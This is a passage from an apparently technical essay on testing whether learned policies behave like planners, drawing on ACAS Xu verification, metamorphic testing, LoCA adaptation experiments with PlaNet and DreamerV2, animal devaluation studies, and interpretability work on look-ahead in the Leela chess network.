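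Bak and Tran then limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the rounded system, and the original networks could still give different advice between grid points. The analysis also checks the distance only once a second, while two fast aircraft flying head-on can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging its starting sets.

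### Was the compression to blame?

Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the networks but not on the original table, so they did not establish whether the compression or the table caused the collisions. The compression would be at fault if the table kept the aircraft apart in the same encounters, but if the table's advice also led to collisions, the problem would be in the planning or the world model. The table may not have been available to them, since Julian and Kochenderfer mention that some of the ACAS X systems were not public.

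In the trace of the first collision, the networks responded as soon as they could, and Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented the collision. The table presumably has the same range limit, so compression probably didn't cause it. In the fourth, the advice switched when the intruder's direction, measured as an angle, jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction but are far apart as numbers, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. That looks more like a problem with the networks' inputs than with the plan.

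The second collision is harder to attribute. A planner that accounts for a possible turn by the intruder can reasonably advise a manoeuvre that proves unnecessary when the intruder flies straight. It is hard to see why a good plan would continue the manoeuvre for most of a minute until the aircraft collided, but only the table's scores could settle the matter.

The networks that Julian and colleagues evaluated in 2018 were also different, with 45 units per layer instead of 50. But the collisions wouldn't contradict the simulation results even if the networks were the same, because a near-collision rate of 1.45 per 10,000 allows for encounters like these.

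### A proof in a narrower world

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had proved the safety of two simpler systems of their own, HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They solved a Markov decision process for each and trained small networks on the resulting tables. The networks matched the table's advisory 97.9% of the time for HorizontalCAS and 94.9% for VerticalCAS.

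Their analysis runs forwards. It divides the possible states into cells and uses a verification tool to find every advisory that a network could give anywhere in each cell. It then works out which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeats this until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the final set contains no near-collision, the system is safe. The method deliberately overestimates what can happen by assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. A successful proof is therefore reliable under its assumptions, but a near-collision in the final set may be a false alarm. A collision found by Bak and Tran's backward search is not a false alarm once they have replayed it on the original networks.

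Both systems passed, but under a more predictable model than the planner's. In the planner's model for HorizontalCAS, the intruder can turn at up to 1 degree per second. The planner weighs the risk of collision against a penalty for alerts, so it can accept a very small risk, whereas the proof fails if a collision is possible at all. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore assumed that the intruder flies exactly straight and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. They then proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet. When they allowed slight variations in the turn rates, the proof failed. They lowered the penalty for alerts in the decision process, solved it again and retrained the networks. The new networks tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second but gave more alerts.

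The VerticalCAS proof tolerated much more. It held even when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, a wider range than the planner's model included for any active advisory. But the proof assumed that the intruder flew level, and when there was no alert, it allowed the drone less freedom to manoeuvre than the planner's model did.

The analysis could also reveal the cause of a failure. With a three-second pilot delay, near-collisions became reachable because the networks kept reversing their advice. If the intruder was slightly above, the networks advised a descent, but the pilot might still be following an older instruction to climb. The drone would rise past the intruder, and the networks would then advise a climb. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against a second reversal, the proof succeeded again. The world model explained a danger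 in how the pilot, aircraft and networks behaved together, but not what inside the networks produced the reversals.

These proofs take a lot of computation even for small networks. The HorizontalCAS analysis needed 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time for networks with only 125 hidden units each, at a single speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran checked their larger networks at the same two speeds and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two hours of processor time.

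Their method only has to run the network, so its feasibility depends mainly on the number of possible inputs, not the network's size or complexity. Distance, direction, heading and two speeds fit on a grid, but a camera image has thousands of values, and chess has far too many positions to list. Methods that analyze each layer avoid listing every input, but Bak and Tran note that they can be difficult to scale to large networks. Each of the prototype networks has around 13,000 weights, compared with 270 million in the largest ChessBench network. All of these proofs also depend on the accuracy of the equations of motion they use.

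### What simulated flights can show

Simulation can put an upper bound on how often a system fails, but it can't prove that failure is impossible. If a system failed in at least 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 459 independent runs would be at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. So after 459 runs without a failure, we can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. For small failure rates, the number of failure-free runs needed for the same confidence is about 4.6 divided by the rate, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs.

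Bak and Tran measured how well random sampling would find the collisions in their prototype. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude, choosing the starting conditions uniformly at random. Each batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. They then ran another 100 batches with the aircraft converging in altitude, which averaged only 0.07 collisions each. At that rate, about 93% of batches would contain no collisions.

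The collisions that sampling did find were also less varied. Their fastest drone flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found collisions with drones flying at 882 and 964. Their slowest intruder at the same altitude flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the backward search.

A sampling bound also applies only to the mixture of encounters that the simulation draws from. Bak and Tran sampled evenly across the whole operating range, while Julian and colleagues used a mixture intended to reflect how aircraft actually fly, so their failure rates measure different things. Runs without failures are not evidence about situations outside the mixture, such as the unpainted risky door. But simulations can include noisy sensors and turning intruders, which the proofs often have to leave out, so a designer has good reason to use both.

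### Failures that a planner could have avoided

Some collisions found in simulation may be unavoidable. For example, a fast intruder that chases a slow drone will catch it whatever the policy does. To judge the policy, we need to know whether a better choice was available, and we can use a planner to check.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner in this way. Its tool, AIProbe, generates thousands of tasks and searches in a simulator for a sequence of actions that solves each one. If the search succeeds and the agent fails, the agent is at fault. In a simple grid world where the agent must avoid lava, about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks had no solution. An agent that planned with an accurate model solved all the others, while one whose model left out the lava failed about 2,140 of them.

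The results on an ACAS Xu task are harder to interpret. The search solved about 9,975 of the 10,000 tasks. The standard agent failed about 263 of these by one count, but another count gives only 54 failures. Agents whose inputs left out the distance to the intruder failed only about 120, which is surprising for a collision-avoidance system. The agent also apparently learned by trial and error rather than from the table, so these figures are weak evidence about the compressed networks. More generally, a successful plan proves that the failure was avoidable in the simulator, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it was unavoidable unless the search covered every possibility.

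Searching for the best plan at every test state quickly becomes impractical. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found a way to identify avoidable failures without running a planner. They take a state *s* and make it easier in some obvious way, for example by removing a car from a road, to obtain a state *t*. If the policy fails more often in *t* than in *s*, it must be making a mistake in *t*. In symbols, with *P* for the policy's probability of failure and *P*\* for the lowest probability that any policy could achieve,

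*P*(*t*) > *P*(*s*) ≥ *P*\*(*s*) ≥ *P*\*(*t*)

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the third because *t* is at least as easy as *s*. So the policy's failure rate in *t* is higher than it needs to be. The tester has to know enough about the world to be sure that *t* is no harder than *s*, but doesn't need to know the best action in either state.

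Eniser and colleagues tried this on policies for three games. In a driving game small enough that they could compute the right answers, the test found, on average, 553 of the 589 faulty states in the pool. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they found that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so a simple count of crashes would have included many that the policy could not have prevented. However, a policy that fails just as often in the easy state as in the hard one still passes the test.

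They also tried a faster version that fixes the random events in advance and checks whether any policy could then have succeeded. This can count a sensible choice as a fault. If the random events at the junction make the risky left door give a reward of 10, going right for 5 looks like a mistake, although it was the better decision given the odds. In the spacecraft game the problem was rare, and 98% of the faults this version found were also faults under the stricter definition.

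In *classical planning*, where actions have deterministic results and the world model lists what each action requires and changes, a computer can find suitable pairs of states automatically. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) does this with *simulation relations*. State *t* simulates state *s* if every move from *s* has a counterpart from *t*, and the resulting states are related in the same way. Any plan that works from *s* then has a matching plan from *t*, so a policy that does worse from *t* than from *s* has missed a better plan from *t*. According to the paper, deciding directly whether a policy is suboptimal in a given state is as hard as optimal planning itself, so these comparisons can save a lot of computation.

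*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to simulated household robots that complete their tasks inefficiently. One robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the testers told it to visit another place on the way. This showed that the longer route was not the best available, and the testers did not need to know which route was. On average, 31.9% of their tests on four systems found an inefficient choice of this kind. Some of the tests change only irrelevant features of the room, such as the colour of the lighting or the material of the furniture. If the robot then finds a shorter route, its original choice was inefficient, and it was probably responding to something irrelevant to the task.

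## Does the policy change when the world model changes?

One way to test a learned policy is to change something that should affect its choice. If a planner chooses an action for its payoff and the payoff falls far enough, the planner switches to another action. A policy that has learned why the planner chose the action, as well as which action it chose, should switch too. Psychologists have used this idea since the early 1980s to tell planned actions from habits. The opposite test changes something that should make no difference. For example, a robot should not find a shorter route because the lighting changed colour.

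### Food that the rat no longer wants

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced the test, *outcome devaluation*, in 1981. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt et al., 2018) describes two ways of then making the food unattractive: experimenters can let the rat eat its fill in its home cage, or pair the food with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food, because otherwise the rat could learn afresh that pressing leads to something unpleasant. Without food, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it already knows, that the lever produces this food and that this food is no longer worth having.

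After moderate training, rats press a lever less for devalued food than for food they still want, but after the long training Adams studied in 1982, they keep pressing for the devalued food. Before the devaluation, both groups press the lever and get food, so an observer could not tell which was acting out of habit.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this in 2005 with two controllers in the brain. One plans by searching through the likely consequences of each action. The other stores a single value for each action and adjusts it gradually as rewards arrive. The stored value of pressing the lever does not record that it came from food, so spoiling the food leaves it unchanged until the rat presses again and experiences the result. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain relies on whichever controller is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so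 it dominates early on. With long training the stored values become reliable, while planning still requires approximations, so the brain comes to rely on the stored values.

Researchers have had trouble finding the same shift in people. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, which made one pedal pointless. The extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing it. In another experiment, people pressed keys for snacks and then ate their fill of one of them. Those with one day of training cut their presses for that snack by 1.1 per second, and those with three days cut them by 1.65. If the longer training had produced a habit, the second group should have cut back less.

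Two later teams also found no effect of longer training, but most of their participants barely changed their behaviour after the devaluation, and both teams concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with money, in which one outcome changed from a gain to a loss, and 71 of the 107 participants clearly adjusted. The other 36 tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much people changed was modest, at 0.32, but it points to a serious weakness in the test, because someone who keeps pressing may be planning sensibly for something they still want.

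A phone app that people used in daily life has had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training made the app's users less sensitive to devaluation. However, an exploratory analysis linked cache-like learning, measured in a separate task, to planned behaviour, the reverse of what the two-controller account would suggest. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) tried a different test, in which responding prevents the reward, and it did not reveal habits either. The evidence for a shift from planning to cache is therefore much stronger in rats than in people. The distinction is easier to apply to machines, because engineers know which ones run a planner when they act.

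### A lower payoff at the junction

Suppose the reward behind the right door at the junction falls from 5 to 2, and someone updates the planner's world model to match. The risky red door on the left is still worth 4, so the planner now goes left. The cached policy still follows the rule "red, go right" and receives 2, so its regret is 4 − 2 = 2. It can't adjust to the change because its input includes the color of the left door but not the reward behind the right one, and nobody has retrained it.

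A smaller change would not have tested anything. If the right door's payoff had fallen only to 4.5, the planner would have kept going right too. The tester can use the world model to find the threshold for switching doors, which is 4.

The tester also has to compare the policy's choices before and after the change. At the risky door without paint, the student used to go left by mistake, which reduced its reward by 1. Now that the right door gives a reward of only 2, left is the best choice there, so the student's choice matches the planner's even though nothing in the student has changed. A tester who looked at this door only after the change might conclude that the policy had adapted.

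Any network that engineers distil once and then leave alone will not respond to a later change in the world model unless the change shows up in its input. The HorizontalCAS networks, for example, needed retraining before a lower penalty for alerts could affect their advice. The result is less obvious for systems that keep learning, because new experience can correct the world model, and the corrected model can then be used to retrain the policy.

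### Local Change Adaptation

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for such systems that draws on experiments for detecting planning in people and animals. In this test, called *Local Change Adaptation* (LoCA), an agent can reach either of two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends of its world. A zone around T1 has a one-way boundary, so an agent that enters it can't leave until the episode ends. The reward at T1 then changes, and the agent practises only inside this zone.

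| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where practice starts | Better goal from most places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | anywhere | T1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | only in the zone around T1 | T2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | anywhere | T2 |

The change affects one small area but reverses the best policy almost everywhere. In van Seijen and colleagues' grid of 25 by 4 squares, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 3%, so a reward twice as large justifies about 23 extra steps (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5). In Phase 1, an agent should therefore head for T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. From Phase 2 onwards, the same rule applies with T1 and T2 swapped.

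During Phase 2 the agent never sees the rest of the grid, so it has to work out the consequences there from what it already knows. This corresponds to testing the rat without food. An agent with a good world model and a good planner should head for T2 as soon as Phase 3 begins.

The original score, the *LoCA regret*, measures lost training time, whereas the regret at the junction measures lost reward. It is Σ(1 − *f*)*Δ*, where *f* is the share of test runs that reach T2 in time and *Δ* is the number of training steps between tests. If tests every 1,000 steps gave shares of 0, 0.5 and then always 1, the score would be 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. In the grid, an agent that learned a table of consequences and planned thoroughly with it scored 0. It still scored 0 when van Seijen and colleagues slowed its model learning tenfold, because it had time to learn the model before the test. Two agents without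 a model, Sarsa and Q-learning, scored about 14,900 and 39,500. An agent that had the model but planned very little at each step scored 1,720.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). They pointed out that almost any learning system can improve in Phase 3, when it sees the whole world again, so the time this takes is a poor measure of how it uses a model. Instead, they tested the agent from starting points all over its world during Phase 2, and called it adaptive if its average reward came close to the best possible in both of the first two phases.

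In their own grid experiments, small differences in design determined whether an agent adapted. Three agents each learned a model, stored a value for every square and updated one value per step. They did about equally well in Phase 1. The agent that updated a randomly chosen square adapted in Phase 2. Another had the same kind of model but updated only the square it was standing on, so the values outside the T1 zone didn't change, and it failed. The third predicted two steps ahead, but it also failed because its predictions assumed that it would keep behaving as it had in Phase 1. Sarsa, which has no model, earned more in Phase 2 than either agent that failed, because it still walked to T1 and collected 1 while they mostly wandered back and forth. A higher score in Phase 2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is using a model.

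### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues then tested two well-known systems that learn a world model from camera images. One of them, PlaNet, plans at the moment of decision. It generates many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict their rewards, and generates new sequences similar to the best ones. After several rounds, it performs the first action of its plan and starts again. Wan and colleagues gave it 25 rounds of 4,000 sequences, each 50 actions long, or 5 million imagined actions per decision.

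DreamerV2 and its successor Dreamer 4 train their policies on imagined experience and don't search when they act. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the policy, called the *actor*, trains alongside a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward. According to *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025), DreamerV3's actor and critic use the world model's internal state, which combines a summary of the past with a compressed description of the current input.

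In Phase 1, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 learned to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets and keep it there. Neither adapted in Phase 2. If cached policies were the only obstacle, PlaNet should have adapted, though DreamerV2 might have failed.

Wan and colleagues traced much of the failure to the learned models by mapping the reward that each model predicted at every position of the arm. Both systems train their models on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. When the buffer kept everything, it held many Phase 1 records of T1 with a reward of 4, and the models kept overestimating T1. Neither system recovered properly even in Phase 3, and DreamerV2 was still stuck at the worse target after much longer training. When they cleared the buffer at each change, the models learned the new reward at T1 but no longer made accurate predictions about the rest of the world, where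 the agent had stopped practising. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, a common problem in which training a neural network on new data overwrites what it learned from old data.

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), DreamerV2's model with a large buffer overestimated the reward at T1, predicting about 2.5 at the end of Phase 2 when the true reward was 1. T2 offered only 2, so even a perfect planner using this model would have kept choosing T1. With a small buffer, the model correctly predicted about 1 at T1 but had completely forgotten the reward at T2, so a planner would have had no reason to go there.

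Simple averaging can produce an error of this size. If a share *q* of the records near T1 is new, their average reward is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*. With equal numbers of old and new records, this is 2.5. The average falls below T2's reward of 2 only when more than two-thirds of the records are new. By then, a buffer that discards its oldest records first may also have lost much of its data on other places. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw both effects with a simpler agent in a small grid. With the largest buffers, the agent came close to the best policy early in Phase 2, when new records of T1 already outnumbered the old ones and records of other places remained. Its performance then declined as the buffer lost the records of other places.

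### Stale policy or stale model?

An agent that keeps heading for T1 may have a correct model but a cached policy that has not been updated to match it, or it may have an up-to-date policy based on an incorrect model. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. The same problem arises with the people who kept pressing for a snack, so Vázquez-Millán and colleagues looked at how much each person still liked the devalued outcome. The equivalent for a machine is to read the rewards its model predicts, as Wan and colleagues did.

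This shows whether the model is stale, but the policy could be stale as well. To separate the two, a tester can run a good planner on the learned model, exactly as it stands, and try out both the planner's choice and the policy's choice in the real environment. The total loss then splits into two parts:

best value − policy's value = (best value − planner's value) + (planner's value − policy's value)

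The first bracket is the loss due to the model, and the second is the loss due to the policy. At the junction with the red door, where the right door now actually gives a reward of 2, these are the possibilities.

| Model's value for right | Planner using this model | Policy | Loss due to model | Loss due to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | left | right | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (stale) | right | right | 2 | 0 |
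| 5 (stale) | right | left | 2 | −2 |

In the middle row, the policy agrees perfectly with its world model and has zero regret in that model, but it loses 2 in reality. In the bottom row, the policy makes the right choice even though a different choice is best in its world model, which could happen by luck or because of some other shortcut.

PlaNet's failure is the best evidence that stale models matter, since PlaNet has no cached policy that could go stale. A weak search is an unlikely cause, because the same search was good enough in Phase 1. The evidence for DreamerV2 is less direct. The reward maps show that its model was wrong, and a policy that followed this model faithfully would have failed, but the maps can't show whether the actor followed it.

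An agent can plan before each move and still act on outdated stored estimates. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of the game and searches before every move, but it searches only a few steps ahead (five in its Atari version) and then relies on stored estimates of what the positions it reaches are worth. Van Seijen and colleagues found that it adapted poorly on a version of LoCA. Wan and colleagues later pointed out that the training targets for these estimates come from earlier searches in the replay buffer. Outside the T1 zone, the targets stay the same throughout Phase 2, which they think partly explains the failure.

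A more direct test would be to edit the model by setting DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 to 1, leaving its other predictions alone and giving it no new experience. If the actor switched to T2 immediately, it must be using the predicted reward when it acts, which would be surprising given its design. If it switched only after more imagined practice, it would be following the model with a delay. If it never switched, the problem would be in how the policy learns from the model.

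### Repairing the model

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues came close to this test by changing which experience the agent discards. A full buffer ordinarily discards its oldest records, but theirs discards the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one, so new experience at T1 replaces old experience at T1 and the rest stays. They train a separate network on random behaviour at the start to decide which situations are neighbours. It places situations close together if a single action leads from one to the other, and pushes others apart.

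With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible performance in Phase 2. DreamerV2's model predicted about 1 at T1 and still predicted the reward at T2 correctly. The method also needed much less storage. In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, a simpler agent adapted with about 30,000 records in this buffer but failed with 4.5 million in an ordinary one.

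For PlaNet, this result confirms that the learned model was at fault, because nothing else in the system had to change. For DreamerV2, the new buffer may have helped the policy directly as well as correcting the model, because imagined practice starts from situations in the replay buffer, and a buffer that covers the whole world lets the actor practise everywhere. Wan and colleagues found that this coverage mattered in a simpler agent, which adapted quickly only when the store of situations it used for planning was large enough to keep places outside the T1 zone.

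*Partial models* are another repair. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the world into regions by reward and give each region its own part of the model. In the LoCA tasks, the agent consistently found three regions: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When an unfamiliar reward appears, the agent identifies its region, deletes the old records for that region and retrains only the matching part of the reward model. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster with this method than with local forgetting. The method also worked with noisy rewards and a slippery zone around T1. A version with entirely separate models took three times as much memory and time as the original agent, but one that shared most of the network took about the same amount.

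These results come from small tasks that suit the repairs. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues considered only changes in reward, in worlds that are easy to explore. The arm needs only about 25 actions on average to reach a target, and they caution that longer tasks may need better planning as well as a better model. Partial models rely on rewards to divide up the world, and LoCA has three clearly different rewards. A building could be much harder to divide if the danger moved from one corridor to another without changing the rewards nearby.

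When a repaired Dreamer passes the test, its actor eventually heads for T2 because the corrected model has retrained it. Wan and colleagues freeze the networks during each evaluation but continue training between evaluations, for 500,000 steps of Phase 2 in DreamerV2's case. If an engineer had copied the actor at the end of Phase 1 and installed it in a robot, the copy would have kept heading for T1 however accurate the laboratory's model became. An explanation of the robot's behaviour that used the corrected model would then be wrong. For a policy that is still learning, such an explanation becomes reasonable only after the policy has had time to adapt to the corrected model.

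There is less evidence about later versions of Dreamer. *Mars* (2024) took a DreamerV3 agent trained in Crafter, a simple survival game similar to Minecraft, and tested it in altered versions of the game. Its average reward was 11.5 in the original game, 5.3 with altered terrain, 3.0 with altered task dependencies, and 1.2 when terrain, survival rules and task dependencies all changed. *Mars* concludes that DreamerV3 struggles to adapt quickly even to small differences. But these changes are not local like LoCA's, and the drop could come from a stale model, a stale policy or a world that is harder to survive in. Measuring how much each contributed would require running a planner on DreamerV3's own model.

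## Does the policy still look ahead on its own?

A policy that never consults its world model might still work out the consequences of its actions. The student at the junction learned to choose by the paint, but a network given the chance of loss *p* as an input might have learned to compute 10 − 60*p* and compare it with 5. "It went right because the left door was worth less" would then be a true causal explanation. Commenters on Millidge's post raised this possibility. The network's choices alone can't show whether it looks ahead, because a large enough set of shortcuts can match a search on any finite list of tests. Several researchers have therefore looked inside Leela's policy network, which learned from the results of a tree search, for signs that it takes future moves into account.

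### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, studies a version of Leela with 15 layers. Each layer has 768 numbers, called *activations*, for each of the board's 64 squares. Each layer also has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from every square. The probability of a move depends on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. The paper starts from the guess that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

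Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions that probably do. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They removed every puzzle in which a small Leela network, with 390,000 weights compared to the full network's 109 million, gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They then kept only those in which the full network gave each of these moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move.

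*Activation patching* tests whether Leela's choice of move depends on the information it holds at a particular square. The researchers add, remove or move one piece, looking for a change that makes Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affects the small network's output. They run Leela on both positions, then rerun it on the original with the activations at one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If the winning move becomes less likely, the choice depended on information at that square. They measure the effect in log odds, the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the move's probability.

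In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

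*Attention ablation* blocks a path between squares by setting attention weights to zero. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that one weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 (from 50% to 18%, say) in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of its landing square. This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

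A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. After layer 12, a probe could predict the square where the piece would land two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15%, so the probe was not simply working out the move by itself. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. If the student at the junction received the odds as part of its input, a probe could probably read them from its activations, even though the student's choice depended only on the paint. Patching and ablation are more informative here because they change something inside the network and measure the effect on its choice.

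Even so, none of these tests rules out an elaborate shortcut. The selection removes puzzles that a tiny network can solve, but a network nearly 300 times larger could learn much subtler rules. For example, it might recognise a certain arrangement of king, knight and rook and store the result on h4. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along a single line, and they didn't test whether it compares lines, as a planner does. Their results are also weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, many of which involve sacrifices, but in only 47% of the original set.

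### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this dependence on puzzle type by grouping puzzles according to which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move landed elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves landed on different squares, no head had a strong effect. The layer-12 head also had a larger effect in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer had a larger effect in lines that didn't. A general search procedure would presumably handle all these cases alike, so the network looks more like a set of specialised mechanisms.

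Some of these mechanisms work at more than one distance. The layer-12 head also seems to carry information back from the fifth move when the third and fourth moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square had some effect in most groups of five-move puzzles. The evidence for the seventh move is weaker, because probes predicted its landing square with low accuracy, though better than on a random network.

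Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each with a probability near one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if the network weighed the two lines against each other. Probes could decode the opponent's replies (the second and fourth moves) from the activations, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move and suggested that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

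Cruz says the evidence can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may not matter much when explaining a single move. If the knight sacrifice depends on information about the rook's checkmate, "it gave up the knight because of the mate on h4" is a fair causal explanation either way. The distinction matters more when predicting what the policy will do, since a set of specialised mechanisms could fail in a type of position that none of them covers.

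### Reading a move from each layer

These studies mainly used puzzles that Leela solves, apart from the small set with two good moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong to find out what the network would have played if it had stopped after an earlier layer.

Each layer adds a contribution to the activations it receives. To read a move preference after layer *k*, Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero and pass the result to the network's usual output stage, which turns it into a probability for each legal move. This is a version of the *logit lens*, a technique from research on language models. Leela also rescales its activations within every layer, and the researchers keep the later rescaling steps. They don't train a new decoder, because it would learn to reproduce the network's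 final output and so would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the end.

To check that the readings were meaningful, they entered the layers, numbered 0 to 14, as separate players in a tournament. Ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, while the full network rated 2,268. The preferred move often changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the reading after layer 12 gave 52% to a losing rook move, the one after layer 13 gave 49% to the correct knight sacrifice, and the final output gave that sacrifice 88%.

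### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first after an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct first move. Miłosz and colleagues had suggested that rejecting a winning move can be sensible if the player can't find the moves that must follow it, but the network could find them in these puzzles.

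About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and 46% end in checkmate. In 68% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

The correct move might have ranked first by luck, because the middle layers are weak players and there are many of them. It ranked first at the second-to-last layer in only 44% of the forgotten puzzles. But in 63%, it ranked first partway through the final layer, after the attention heads had acted. The network's last step, a *feed-forward* computation that processes each square separately, then displaced it.

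Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 86% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for this test.

A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the path that leads back from the third move in the layer-12 head displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% for cutting the most heavily used other path in that head. Also cutting a backup path in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control. These figures are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other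 routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead still works in these positions in general, but in any one puzzle the middle layers may have reached the correct move through a simple preference for checks and captures.

The network has a second output, which estimates the result of the game. In forgotten puzzles, it gives the player an average win probability of only 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. So it would be too strong to claim that the whole network detects the win but doesn't play for it. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this output learns to predict results under the network's own kind of play, including the chance that it will miss the winning move.

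### Steering against safe play

To find out what displaces the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues used features that programmers had written into Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For every legal move *m*, they calculated the change Δ*c*(*m*) that the move would make to a feature's score. They then averaged these changes using the move probabilities *π*(*m*) from a given layer:

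preference for *c* = Σ *π*(*m*) Δ*c*(*m*)

The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while their preference for attacking moves declines.

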